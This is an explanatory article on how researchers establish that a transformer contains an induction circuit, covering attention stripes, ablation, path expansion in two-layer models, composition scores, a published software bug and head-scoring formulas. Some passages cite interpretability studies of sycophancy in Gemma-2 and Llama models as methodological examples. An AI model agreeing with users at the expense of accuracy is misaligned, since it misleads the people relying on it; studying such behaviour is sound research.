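# Evidence for induction circuits: attention patterns, ablation, path tests and emergence in training

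## What an induction circuit is and what claiming one involves

An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, that continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how it operates in a two-layer model. A few months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that such circuits may account for most of large language models' ability to learn from their prompts. The circuit is now a stock example in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding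 AI from the Inside*, a survey of that field, use it as a case study three times.

Researchers often spot an induction circuit by eye because, on repeated text, the attention plot for one of its two heads shows a conspicuous diagonal stripe. The stripe is weak evidence, since a head can produce it without contributing to the prediction, and the model may be able to do without even a head that does contribute.

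### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Spacing affects how text is split into tokens. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph is split into "R" and "alph". At every position, the model predicts the next token.

Each position has a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token there. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. A layer can affect later layers only through this stream, and what it adds stays available to them unless one of them removes it.

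A transformer has MLP layers, which process each position separately, and attention layers, which move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including it. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The attention pattern is the full table of these weights, with a row for each position and a column for each position it can draw from.

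An attention head's weights form two circuits that researchers can study separately. The QK circuit, made of the query and key weights, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, made of the value and output weights, determines what the head writes into the residual stream when it attends to a given token. The two circuits are mathematically independent, so a head whose QK circuit picks out exactly the right token may have an OV circuit that does nothing useful with it.

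After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Because a head adds its output to the stream, a researcher can multiply that output by the unembedding matrix to get a good approximation of how much the head directly raised or lowered each token's logit.

### The circuit, step by step

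In the sequence A B C A B, the right continuation is C. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), which traces the circuit on this same sequence, notes that this attention can depend purely on position. After this head has run, the third position contains information about both its own token, C, and the token before it, B.

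The induction head sits in a later layer. At the final B, it computes a query from the current token and compares it with keys computed partly from the marks the earlier head wrote. The attention score is high where the mark matches the current token. Only the third position has the mark "preceded by B", so the head attends to that position, which holds C, and its OV circuit writes C in a form that raises C's logit. Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for a later head reading an earlier head's output into its keys. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values. An induction circuit consists of the induction head and the earlier heads whose outputs determine where it attends.

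The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, so researchers can test for it by repeating a block of random tokens and looking at the attention pattern in the second copy. If the block is L tokens long, the token to copy is always L−1 positions back, so the large weights form a line parallel to the main diagonal, called the attention stripe. A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it, so its line is only one position away and easy to confuse with the attention stripe in a plot.

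### Why one attention layer is not enough

In the first layer, each position holds only its own token and its place in the text. A first-layer head at the final A gives B the same score in the text A B … A as in X B … A, because nothing at B's position records which token came before. The head therefore cannot pick out B because it follows A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) says that B and the second A "initially have no shared information". A previous-token head supplies this information, but heads cannot read its output until the next layer.

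One-layer models can crudely imitate induction. Elhage and colleagues found heads that, at the fragment "R", attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". These heads rely on associations that training has fixed in the weights, whereas an induction circuit can handle pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

The argument so far concerns a single head. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that many heads in one layer can perform induction jointly only if the layer is very large. Their proof uses a two-person game. Alice has a string of k bits, Bob has the position of one bit in the string, and Alice must send one message from which Bob can recover that bit. No scheme guarantees this with a message shorter than k bits. They then write Alice's bits into a text, with a question mark before the bit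 Bob wants, a zero before every other bit, and one more question mark at the end. A model that performs induction correctly has to output Bob's bit.

In a one-layer transformer, the contribution of Alice's positions to the final output does not depend on where Bob's question mark is, so Alice can compute that contribution alone and send it. The length of her message is proportional to the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision. That product must therefore grow at least linearly with the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

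The theorem by itself does not rule out induction in a modest one-layer model on short texts. With 12 heads, 64 dimensions and 16 bits, the product is 12,288, far above a text length of 512 tokens. Training evidence still supports the structural argument, since Olsson and colleagues saw no induction heads form in their ordinary one-layer model. When they changed the design so that each key could blend in the key of the preceding token, in-context learning did appear with one layer. The change gives each key information about the preceding token directly, so a second layer is unnecessary.

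### Two meanings of "in-context learning"

Much of the interest in these circuits comes from their supposed link to in-context learning, in which a model uses information in the prompt to predict better, with no change to its weights. Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways, and using the same name for both has caused much confusion.

Olsson and colleagues measure how much a model's loss, or prediction error, falls over the course of a text. Loss tends to fall because the earlier part reveals the language, the subject, names and other details. Their score compares the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. The other approach measures few-shot learning, which is success on tasks that the prompt shows by example. A prompt might contain ten pairs of inputs and outputs, such as words and their capitalised forms, followed by a new input, and the researcher counts how often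 the model answers correctly.

Loss later in a document and few-shot performance can depend on different mechanisms. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so a mechanism that copies will reduce this loss. Literal copying often can't answer a few-shot question, because the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared both measures across 12 models and concluded that they capture different phenomena and depend on different heads. A result about falling loss therefore needs separate support before anyone extends it to few-shot learning, and vice versa.

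### Six claims under one name

"This model has an induction circuit" can mean at least six things. They run roughly from the easiest to establish to the hardest.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | On repeated text, the head attends to the induction target, the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one. | The head's weight falls somewhere else, for instance on the earlier occurrence itself. |
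| Output | The head's output raises the logit of that token. | The head attends to the target but raises its logit no more than those of other tokens. |
| Dependence | The model needs the head in order to continue the sequence. | The model continues repeated sequences equally well after a researcher removes the head. |
| Wiring | An earlier head steers the induction head to its target. | The induction head still finds the target after a researcher cuts the connection between the two. |
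| Formation | The appearance of the circuit during training brings in-context learning. | In-context learning would have risen just as much if the circuit had not formed. |
| Share | Induction heads account for most of the model's in-context learning. | Most of the in-context learning comes from other components. |

The usual definitions cover only the attention and output claims at the top of this table. Barez and colleagues define an induction head by where it attends and which logit it raises. Olsson and colleagues do the same, using behaviour on repeated random tokens, because reading the mechanism from the weights becomes much harder in large models. A paper that reports "induction heads" in this sense leaves the other four claims open.

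Attention to the induction target and copying need separate measurements. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scores all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each, and seven heads pass both thresholds. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a study of which training examples give rise to particular heads, reports that a probe based on attention alone performed worse than one that covered the whole head, including its OV circuit.

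Researchers often claim too confidently that a model depends on a particular component. The standard test of dependence is ablation, in which a researcher sets the component's output to zero or some neutral value and measures what changes. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes eight small models with attention scores between 0.869 and 0.978 on repeated tokens, where chance would give about 0.011. Although the eight models had similar attention scores, zeroing the single top head did clearly more damage than zeroing random heads in only some of them. In the GPT-2 family, the difference was weak or statistically insignificant.

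If ablating a head has only a weak effect, the head may do nothing, or other heads may compensate for its removal. Compensation is plausible in larger models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, and removing one of fifteen could easily have little visible effect. Removing the whole group is more informative. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated every induction head at once, and models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did badly but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The experiment shows that the models depended on the group for that task, but not which individual heads they needed.

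The wiring claim can be false even when everything above it in the table holds, because a model can perform induction in another way. Elhage and colleagues mention one for models that store position information in the residual stream. An earlier head fetches the position of the first A, and a later head attends to the position after it, which would produce the same stripe. The previous-token head's own attention pattern doesn't help much either, because it shows only that the head attends one step back, not what later heads do with the result. Testing the claim requires intervening on the connection itself, for example by path patching, in which a researcher changes only what one component sends to another and leaves the other paths intact.

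Induction heads and in-context learning often appear in the same short stretch of training, which researchers call a phase change. This timing doesn't establish that the formation of induction heads causes in-context learning, because both could have a common cause. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, intervened on the training data by mixing short copied strings of random tokens into the text on which they trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Induction-head activity rose reliably, but few-shot performance did not improve consistently. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text alone did best on a set of simple function tasks. This counts against the idea that more induction activity automatically improves few-shot learning. It is weaker evidence about whether some minimum of induction activity is necessary, because the models trained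 on natural text alone had induction heads too.

Share is the most ambitious of the six claims, and it is easy to move from claiming dependence to claiming share without noticing. Olsson and colleagues separate the two by rating their evidence for "contributes some" and "contributes majority" separately. For large models, they called the evidence for the majority claim correlational, and it concerned falling loss, not few-shot accuracy.

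### Epiphenomenal patterns

An attention pattern is epiphenomenal when it accompanies a behaviour without contributing to it. The stripe on a head's plot would be epiphenomenal if the head always attended to the right token but its output had no effect on the model's predictions.

An attention plot shows weights, but a head moves value vectors scaled by those weights, and a value vector may be tiny. Elhage and colleagues observed heads that attend to a default token with a small value vector when nothing matches, so they preferred plots that scale each weight by the size of the vector. A head may also write something substantial that no later component uses. More generally, an attention pattern is a poor explanation of the output if replacing it leaves the output unchanged. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts 2019 experiments by Jain and Wallace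 in which drastically different attention weights produced identical predictions.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) give a clear example from outside induction in *Gotta Catch them all*, a study of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) in Google's Gemma-2. When the model took on a sycophantic persona, one head in layer 26 shifted its attention over the prompt more than any other head they examined. Anyone choosing heads by their attention would have started with it, but removing it barely changed the model's output. Jain and colleagues concluded that the shift was a consequence of information already in the residual stream. A backup elsewhere in the network could in principle produce the same null result, so it is safest to call this head "epiphenomenal" only for this behaviour and this kind of removal. The same experiments also found a head in layer 30 that none of the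 six attention measures flagged and that only ablation revealed as important.

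## Reading the circuit from the weights of a two-layer model

An attention plot shows what a head did on one text. Because a head's weights are the same for every text, a researcher who can work out from them where the head will attend and what it will write can also predict its behavior on untested inputs. Elhage and colleagues largely managed this for a language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers.

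Their models usually have 12 heads in each layer. Each head works with vectors of 64 numbers, while the residual stream uses vectors of 768. Leaving out the MLP layers is a drastic simplification, as they acknowledge, but it makes the mathematics tractable. With the attention patterns fixed, such a model only multiplies by matrices and adds, so a researcher can multiply the matrices together to see what each path through the model does to tokens.

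### Every route from token to logit

The notation uses four matrices. E is the embedding, which turns a token into a vector, and U is the unembedding. OV and QK are a head's two circuits, each written as a single matrix. A with a subscript is a head's attention pattern, while A alone is still a token. In A_h ⊗ M, the pattern A_h moves information between positions and M transforms the vector at each position. Id, the identity, replaces A_h when no information moves between positions.

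An attention layer adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream, so it can be written as Id plus the sum of A_h ⊗ OV_h over its heads. The whole model is the product of the embedding, two of these layers and the unembedding. Multiplying this out gives a sum in which each term is one route from the input tokens to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion.

| Route | Term | Number of terms | What it can do |
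|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | Id ⊗ U·E | 1 | Predict the next token from the current token alone |
| Single head | A_h ⊗ U·OV_h·E | 24 | Change the logits according to the tokens one head attends to |
| Pair of heads | (A_h2·A_h1) ⊗ U·OV_h2·OV_h1·E | 144 | Move information on from where an earlier head put it |

The direct path can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". For a single head, U·OV·E is a table with a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens, or about 2.5 billion entries. It gives the change in every logit when the head attends fully to a given token. The paths through a pair of heads, one in each layer, are cases of V-composition. For example, two heads that each attend one token back would together fetch information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head.

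This expansion takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that a head copies whatever it attends to. Explaining why the head attends where it does requires a second expansion.

### Every route to an attention score

Leaving position aside, a first-layer head's score for a pair of tokens is an entry in another fixed table, Eᵀ·QK·E. (The raised T means that rows and columns change places.)

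By the second layer, the residual stream at each position holds the token's embedding plus the outputs of 12 first-layer heads. Each query and key is therefore a sum of 13 parts, so the attention score between them is a sum of 169 products. One product uses only the two tokens' embeddings. In 12, a first-layer head contributes only to the query, which is Q-composition, and in another 12, a first-layer head contributes only to the key, which is K-composition. In the remaining 144, first-layer heads contribute to both. Elhage and colleagues write each product in the form A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W, where A_q describes how information moved between positions before it entered the query, A_k does the same for the key, and W is a table of scores for pairs of tokens.

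The induction circuit uses the term

Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W, with W = Eᵀ·QK₂·OV₁·E

where A_prev is the pattern of the previous-token head, OV₁ belongs to that head and QK₂ belongs to the induction head. On the query side, Id means that nothing has moved, so the query comes from the current token's own embedding. On the key side, the previous-token head has taken the token before each position, passed its embedding through OV₁ and added the result to the stream. QK₂ then compares the two. The score that the current position gives to an earlier position is therefore the entry of W for the current token and the token *before* that earlier position.

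If W has large entries where the two tokens are the same and small entries elsewhere, the score is high at every position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token. This term does not depend on the token at the position being scored, so the rule works for any continuation.

Take the sequence A B C A, and suppose W is 5 for identical tokens and 0 for all others. At the final A, the head computes these scores:

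| Position | Token | Token before it | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Since e⁵ is about 148.4 and e⁰ is 1, position 2 gets an attention weight of 148.4/151.4, or about 0.98. If the OV circuit adds 3 to the logit of any token to which the head attends fully, B's logit rises by 3 × 0.98, or about 2.9. A's logit rises by 0.04 from its two positions combined, and C's rises by 0.02. The odds of B against a token whose logit the head doesn't change rise about 19-fold.

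If an unrelated token X replaces the first A, the token before position 2 is no longer a match and the score there falls to 0. All four positions then get a quarter of the attention each. Position 2 still holds B, so the change comes entirely from what the previous-token head wrote there. (A trained induction head would fall back on its default token, at the start of the text.)

A score of 5 is enough only because the text is short. If there were 500 positions and the other 499 scored 0, a score of 5 would get about 23% of the attention, and B would gain only 0.7. The head would need a score of about 10 to get back to 98%.

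### Finding the heads

In a real model nobody knows in advance which of the 24 heads to put into this formula. Two heads can work together only if the later one reads from directions in the stream to which the earlier one writes. Since each head writes to at most 64 of the 768 dimensions, many pairs hardly interact. Elhage and colleagues looked for the pairs that do with a composition score, which for K-composition is

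‖QK₂·OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ × ‖OV₁‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Q-composition score transposes QK₂, and the V-composition score replaces it with the later head's OV matrix. Each final score subtracts a baseline, the score that random matrices of the same shape would get, which is about 0.036 in a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Most pairs of heads fell below this baseline.

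In the diagram that Elhage and colleagues originally published, the only clear composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and somewhat to the current token and the one two back. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the second-layer heads often attended to an earlier instance of the next token, for example inside the names "Dursley" and "Potters". One famous paragraph is weak evidence, so the researchers also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads attended in the same way, even though random tokens lack the statistical patterns of ordinary language.

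Elhage and colleagues found the heads by examining the weights. Attention plots suggested what the heads might be doing, and they then used the weights again to test that explanation.

### Tests for copying and matching

If the explanation is right, an induction head's table U·OV·E should raise the logit of the attended token itself. The table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarized it using its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Here v is a weighted combination of tokens, such as a set of plural words. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination.

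A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many that are complex numbers. A copying matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues. A common summary is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which is 1 if all are positive and near 0 for a random matrix. Elhage and colleagues judged from the eigenvalues that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, and they reached the same view by reading the tables.

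A test of whether a head copies tokens has to cover the whole path from embedding through OV to unembedding. OV only maps directions in the residual stream to other directions, and the direction that represents a token at the input may differ from the one that raises its logit at the output.

Even on the whole route, positive eigenvalues show only that a head copies "on average", as Elhage and colleagues put it. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and a head with this table, where each column gives the effects of attending to one token:

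| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of token 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | −2 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to token 1 *lowers* its logit. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so a large positive entry for some tokens can offset a negative entry for others.

Elhage and colleagues considered other measures, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, and thought none of them fully robust. Copying is hard to measure partly because it has no sharp boundary. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs without repeating any particular token.

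The same test applies to W, the table in the K-composition term. Positive eigenvalues there mean that a token's attention scores are high, on average, for positions that follow a copy of that token. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by how positive its eigenvalues were on the two tests. All the induction heads were in the corner where both are strongly positive.

They anticipated the objection that this argument is circular, since they had picked these heads for their large K-composition and then offered the K-composition term as evidence. They replied that a large composition score does not determine the sign of the eigenvalues. The two heads could have interacted strongly through a table with mostly negative eigenvalues, or with a balanced mix of positive and negative ones. Choosing heads by K-composition also did not make their OV circuits likely to copy.

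### The software bug

After publication, the team found that the composition diagram showed a different quantity from the one they had defined, because of an error in a library they had written to speed up their calculations.

The speed-up depends on reordering products. For two matrices M and N, the products MN and NM have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a calculation on a 50,000 × 50,000 table can become one on a 64 × 64 matrix. But reordering can change the Frobenius norm, and the norm of MN can be zero when that of NM is not. The library nevertheless also reordered products when computing norms, by moving a factor from one end to the other.

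The faulty score accidentally measured how much the induction head's *query* uses the same directions to which the previous-token head had moved its information. An induction circuit needs exactly this arrangement, so the score picked out induction heads very well and filtered out most other composition. The bug is therefore part of the reason the results so cleanly showed one first-layer head feeding a few induction heads.

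The corrected diagram still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, but it shows more composition overall. Two of the induction heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The simple term with A_prev is therefore a minimal version of the circuit, and at least two heads in this model use a more elaborate version.

The correction also makes the circularity question more serious, because the score used to select the heads favoured the induction arrangement. The reply still holds, since both the faulty score and the intended one are norms. Reversing the sign of the previous-token head's output weights would leave both scores unchanged but make every positive eigenvalue of W negative. The bug affected no other diagram, so it does not change the eigenvalue results.

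An independent replication by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests how much the minimal version leaves out. Redwood had found induction heads in its own two-layer attention-only models, and Olsson and colleagues published its comment. Redwood replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured what share of the damage from removing the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, a simple rule using only exact matches and the first token of the text avoided about 65%. Allowing the head to match two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10 percentage points, which fits with the extra head in the corrected diagram. This still left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

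Redwood also found, by analyzing the weights, that K-composition with the previous-token head dominates the QK circuit. In its account, the previous-token head copies token information into a new set of directions in the residual stream, where it doesn't interfere with the embedding of the token already there, and the induction head's QK matrix maps it back.

### Do pairs of heads matter in aggregate?

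Elhage and colleagues had set aside the 144 virtual heads because no pair showed much V-composition. Many small effects could still add up, so they checked with an ablation. The difficulty is that a virtual head exists only in the expanded equation, and there is no single vector in the running model to set to zero. They got round this by running the model several times:

1. They run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
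2. They run it again with those patterns forced on the heads, but add nothing from any head to the stream. Only the direct path reaches the logits. They record the loss, and save what each head would have written.
3. They run it with the same patterns and add the outputs saved in step 2. The heads computed these from bare token embeddings, so the loss now reflects the direct path and the single heads. They save the new outputs that the heads compute during this run.
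4. They add the outputs saved in step 3, which include the contribution of pairs.

Each drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal contribution of longer paths. Pairs of heads contributed little. Among single heads, those in the second layer mattered more than those in the first.

This result shows only the effect of removing V-composition. Q-composition and K-composition influence a head only by changing where it attends, and every run uses the attention patterns of the intact model. Even in step 2, when no head adds anything to the stream, the induction heads attend to the right places because their patterns come from step 1, when the previous-token head's output was present. The previous-token head might add almost nothing to the logits directly, but the induction heads in this model rely on it completely to find their targets.

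### How far the weights support the claim

In a model this small, the weights give good evidence for the attention, output and wiring claims. The matching table and the plots on random tokens both support the attention claim. The copying test supports the output claim, subject to the reservation about individual tokens. Elhage and colleagues also multiplied one induction head's actual output by the unembedding and found that it raised the right logits on parts of the Harry Potter paragraph.

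This approach strengthens the wiring claim most, because the expansion identifies a specific product of weights that would let an induction head find its target. An attention plot cannot show how the head does this. The architecture also helps to rule out the alternative mechanism, which relies on stored positions, because these models add position information only to queries and keys, so heads cannot pass it on.

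The weights show that the K-composition connection exists and has the right form, but its term is one of 169 that make up the attention score. Its contribution on a given text also depends on the other terms and on the softmax, so measuring it requires an intervention such as path patching.

Layer normalisation rescales the input to each layer by a factor that depends on that input. Most of this operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the variable factor cannot, so the sizes of paths through different layers aren't strictly comparable.

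The claim that the model needs its induction heads to continue a repeated sequence requires other evidence, because the term-importance analysis shows only that second-layer heads as a group reduce the loss. Elhage and colleagues also warn that a weight can be zero because another head already performs the same function. It is therefore risky to infer from one head's weights what the model would do without that head.

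This is a detailed study of one model. Elhage and colleagues say that small two-layer models often have this simple structure, "though not always".

### Why the same reading fails in large models

Path expansion works because attention layers with fixed patterns are linear, so the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of the separate outputs. MLP layers are nonlinear, so a model that includes them can't be expanded into a sum over paths in the same way. If an MLP layer sits between the embedding and an induction head, the head's keys may depend on combinations of features that no fixed table of token pairs can capture. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Since many heads take input from MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could explain less than the remaining third.

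Depth would be a problem even without MLP layers. With 12 heads per layer, each extra layer multiplies the number of paths by 13. Two layers give 169 paths, and twelve layers give about 23 trillion. Nearly all of these may be negligible individually, but someone would have to show that their sum is negligible too. The number of terms in an attention score grows even faster, because the query and the key each have their own set of paths. The score for a third-layer head already has 169 × 169, or 28,561, terms.

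*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) removes one of the obstacles. It studies language models that fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, and converts trained models into versions without layer normalisation, so that the residual stream splits exactly into additive parts. It can then divide an induction head's score into products of query parts and key parts, much as Elhage and colleagues did. It also ablates heads to find which of the ones attending to the relevant tokens actually matter.

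Most weight-based studies of larger models address only a narrower question, such as whether two heads could communicate. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the original composition score is a poor guide to this because a few strong directions can dominate it. If an earlier head writes with equal strength to exactly the 64 dimensions from which a later head reads, their composition score is only 0.125. If both heads instead concentrated nearly all their weight on one shared direction, the score would be close to 1.

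Their alternative, the projection kernel, measures how much the two sets of directions overlap, regardless of strength. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical sets, and two random sets in a 768-dimensional stream would score about 5.3. In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel was large for exactly two pairs of heads, each joining a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and noisier elsewhere. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with MLP layers, the two measures agree well, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation falls to between −0.25 and 0.19. Researchers mostly look at the highest-scoring pairs, so the choice of measure largely determines which connections they find.

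In GPT-2 small, the projection kernel again links previous-token heads in the fifth and sixth layers to induction heads. But one of these previous-token heads also overlaps strongly with many other later heads, as does what Yamagiwa and colleagues call an "identity head". A high overlap therefore isn't enough to identify an induction circuit. The measure also discards the sign and content of what one head sends to another, and Elhage and colleagues needed both for their matching test.

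Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, multiply the earlier head's OV matrix by the later head's QK matrix and check whether the product resembles a multiple of the identity matrix plus noise, as it should if the later head recovers what the earlier one copied. They also count the tokens that match themselves better than they match any other token. Each token counts equally, so strong matches for a few cannot hide failures for the rest, as they can with eigenvalues. In a two-layer model trained to copy, both the resemblance to the identity and the overlap between the heads' main directions rose abruptly when the model began to copy sequences unlike its training data. They also report signs that early and late heads share a set of directions in pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters.

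The previous-token side of the circuit may be spread across more heads in such models than the term with a single A_prev implies. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a language model's weights into simpler components and finds previous-token behaviour in most heads of one layer. These heads read from partly different directions and write to largely different ones. The evidence for this is weak by the paper's own account, but if the finding is right, measuring one pair of heads at a time would miss part of the connection.

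Other tests try to predict which heads are induction heads without running the model. Many current models encode position by rotating queries and keys. In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) computes from a head's weights how much this rotation can change its attention scores. An induction head matches tokens wherever they occur, so this number should be low. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between this number and the measured induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74.

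That relationship is strong for a single number, but it is not enough to identify a circuit. In Mistral-7B, the ten strongest induction heads all had values in the lowest 30%, but that range contains about 300 heads. Bento describes a low value as necessary but not sufficient, and as a measure of what a head can do rather than what it does on a given text. The number also leaves out the OV circuit, so it is not evidence for or against the output claim.

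A language model made a more complete search. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three character-level models on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Each had four layers with six attention heads, as well as MLP layers. Kundu removed the embedding and unembedding and gave the remaining weights to Claude Opus 5.5, which could do calculations on them but could not run the network. Without being told how to search, Claude computed the eigenvalues or singular values of each head's QK and OV products and the composition scores between heads, and compared those scores with the scores of random matrices. Each model had one head above Kundu's threshold for an induction head, and Claude identified it in all 15 runs.

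The result shows that this kind of analysis can find an induction head despite MLP layers, at least with only 24 heads to search. Kundu judged answers by the heads' attention on repeated random characters, so the experiment confirms where the heads attend but not that they copy or that the models need them. Claude also named several last-layer heads that had much lower induction scores. In the Python model, it missed the strongest previous-token head, which was in the third layer, because it had concluded that previous-token heads must be in the first layer, where Elhage and colleagues had found theirs.

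## Heads that show the attention stripe but do not copy

Kundu judged Claude's answers by measuring attention on repeated random characters. Most searches for induction heads in large models start with this kind of test, and some use no other. The test measures only where a head attends. Some heads pass it without directly affecting the prediction, and others make the token they attend to less likely.

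### Where the stripe comes from

Suppose a researcher gives a model a block of N random tokens twice in a row. In the second copy, an induction head attends N − 1 positions back and a duplicate-token head attends N positions back. A previous-token head attends one position back regardless of N.

The first copy of a repeated sequence has no induction stripe because its tokens have no earlier occurrence to match. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) shows this in a small model that works on random vectors instead of words. When a block of eight vectors is repeated, the first-layer heads attend along the first line below the diagonal. The second-layer heads attend along the seventh line below it, but only in the second half of the sequence.

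Olsson and colleagues used random sequences to exclude heads that attend to any earlier token that would make a plausible continuation. In ordinary text, such a head might attend from "Harry" to an earlier "Potter" because training has linked the two words, even if "Harry" had not occurred before. In a random block, no token is a more plausible continuation than any other.

A head that always attends 24 positions back would still pass a test with 25-token blocks. Changing the block length exposes it:

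| Head | Distance back when N = 25 | Distance back when N = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 24 | 39 |
| Duplicate-token | 25 | 40 |
| Previous-token | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed distance of 24 | 24 | 24 |

Very short blocks don't distinguish induction heads from previous-token heads. In A B A B, the induction target is one position back, so both kinds of head would produce the same line.

Tests on random tokens show what a head can do, but not how much it does this in ordinary text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention on prose in Mistral-7B and found that under two percent of the attention went to the classic induction route.

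### How Olsson and colleagues score heads

Olsson and colleagues give each head one score for where it attends and another for what it writes. For the first, the prefix-matching score, they generate a block of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones. They repeat the block four times and prepend a start-of-sequence token. The score is the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences, averaged over 10 such sequences.

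In the fourth copy, each token has three targets, 24, 49 and 74 positions back. If each target counted separately, even a perfect head would average only 0.5 over the whole sequence, because its weights at any position can't add up to more than one. The paper reports scores as high as 0.94, so the score presumably sums the weights on all the targets or counts only one of them.

The published description of the score is wrong, which matters to anyone reimplementing it. It gives the target as the token that *preceded* the earlier occurrence, which is N + 1 positions back. In the paper's introduction, induction heads are correctly described as finding "tokens preceded by the present token". According to the change log, a correction in September 2022 replaced this description elsewhere in the paper with the wrong one.

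Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give an unambiguous formula for a block that occurs twice:

I = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. The sum leaves out the last position because the earlier occurrence of its token ends the first copy, so the token after that occurrence is the first token of the second copy.

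The copying score uses a different text, 25 random tokens without repetition. Olsson and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. They take what the head writes into the residual stream and multiply it by the unembedding, which gives a change in every logit.
2. They subtract the mean change and set all negative results to zero.
3. They divide the amount by which the head raises the token it attends to by the amount for all tokens in the sample.
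4. By their account, this ratio runs from 0, when the head raises only other tokens, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended token. They rescale it to run from −1 to 1, so a ratio r becomes 4r − 1.

The start-of-sequence token was left out here by mistake, so some heads that match prefixes in real text got anomalously low scores. In small attention-only models, both scores correlate well with the corresponding eigenvalue tests on the weights.

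Many researchers use only the first score. *What Survives the Reset* and *Copy-Paste Language Models* both call a head an induction head if its attention score exceeds 0.3. This cutoff is hard to apply across papers. Bajaj and colleagues report an average induction score of 0.31 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, so a cutoff of 0.3 would include roughly half the model's heads. Olsson and colleagues found a clear subset of high-scoring heads in their models. Such different distributions suggest that the papers may not be measuring quite the same thing.

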